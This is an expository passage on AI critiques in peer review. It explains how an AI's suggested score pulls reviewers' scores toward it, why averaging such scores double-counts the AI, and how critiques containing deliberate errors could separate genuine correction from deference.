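One expert doubted that a study mattered outside one location. The models' reviews mentioned this limitation but didn't treat it as serious, so a reader would have learned something new from a low score by the expert. But the expert hadn't seen the models' reviews, and might have given a higher score after reading in them that the study was internationally excellent.

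In this invented example, the AI's critique suggests a score of 4. Three people have different impressions of the paper, and reading the critique moves each of them partway toward 4.

| Own impression | Score if unaffected | Score if moved halfway | Score if moved nine-tenths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 |

A score can still be useful after a critique has influenced it. An editor who knew that everyone had moved halfway to 4 could double each score's distance from 4 to recover the original impressions. But if people can give only whole numbers, all three scores in the last column become 4, and the editor can't recover the impressions. In practice, the editor also doesn't know how far each person moved. A 5.5 could come from someone who thought 7 and moved halfway, or from someone who thought 5.5 and ignored the critique.

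Influence also leads to double counting. If the editor averages the second person's 5.5 with the AI's 4, the result is 4.75. The AI's score has three-quarters of the weight in that result, because it already had half the weight in the 5.5.

People who score before seeing the AI's critique avoid this, but their scores can't reflect faults that only the AI noticed. If the critique correctly points out that a proof fails, a score given afterward should be more accurate. The earlier score is better for finding out what the person can add to the AI, while the later one may be the better final verdict.

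An editor who collects both can also see how far the critique moved each person. In the TASTE study, agreement on confident preferences rose after researchers talked to a colleague, who could correct a misreading. An AI critique might also correct misreadings, but a colleague can answer questions and change their own mind, while a fixed critique can only change the reader's. To tell correction from deference, a researcher would need to show some people sound critiques and others critiques with planted mistakes, then check whether both kinds moved the scores equally.
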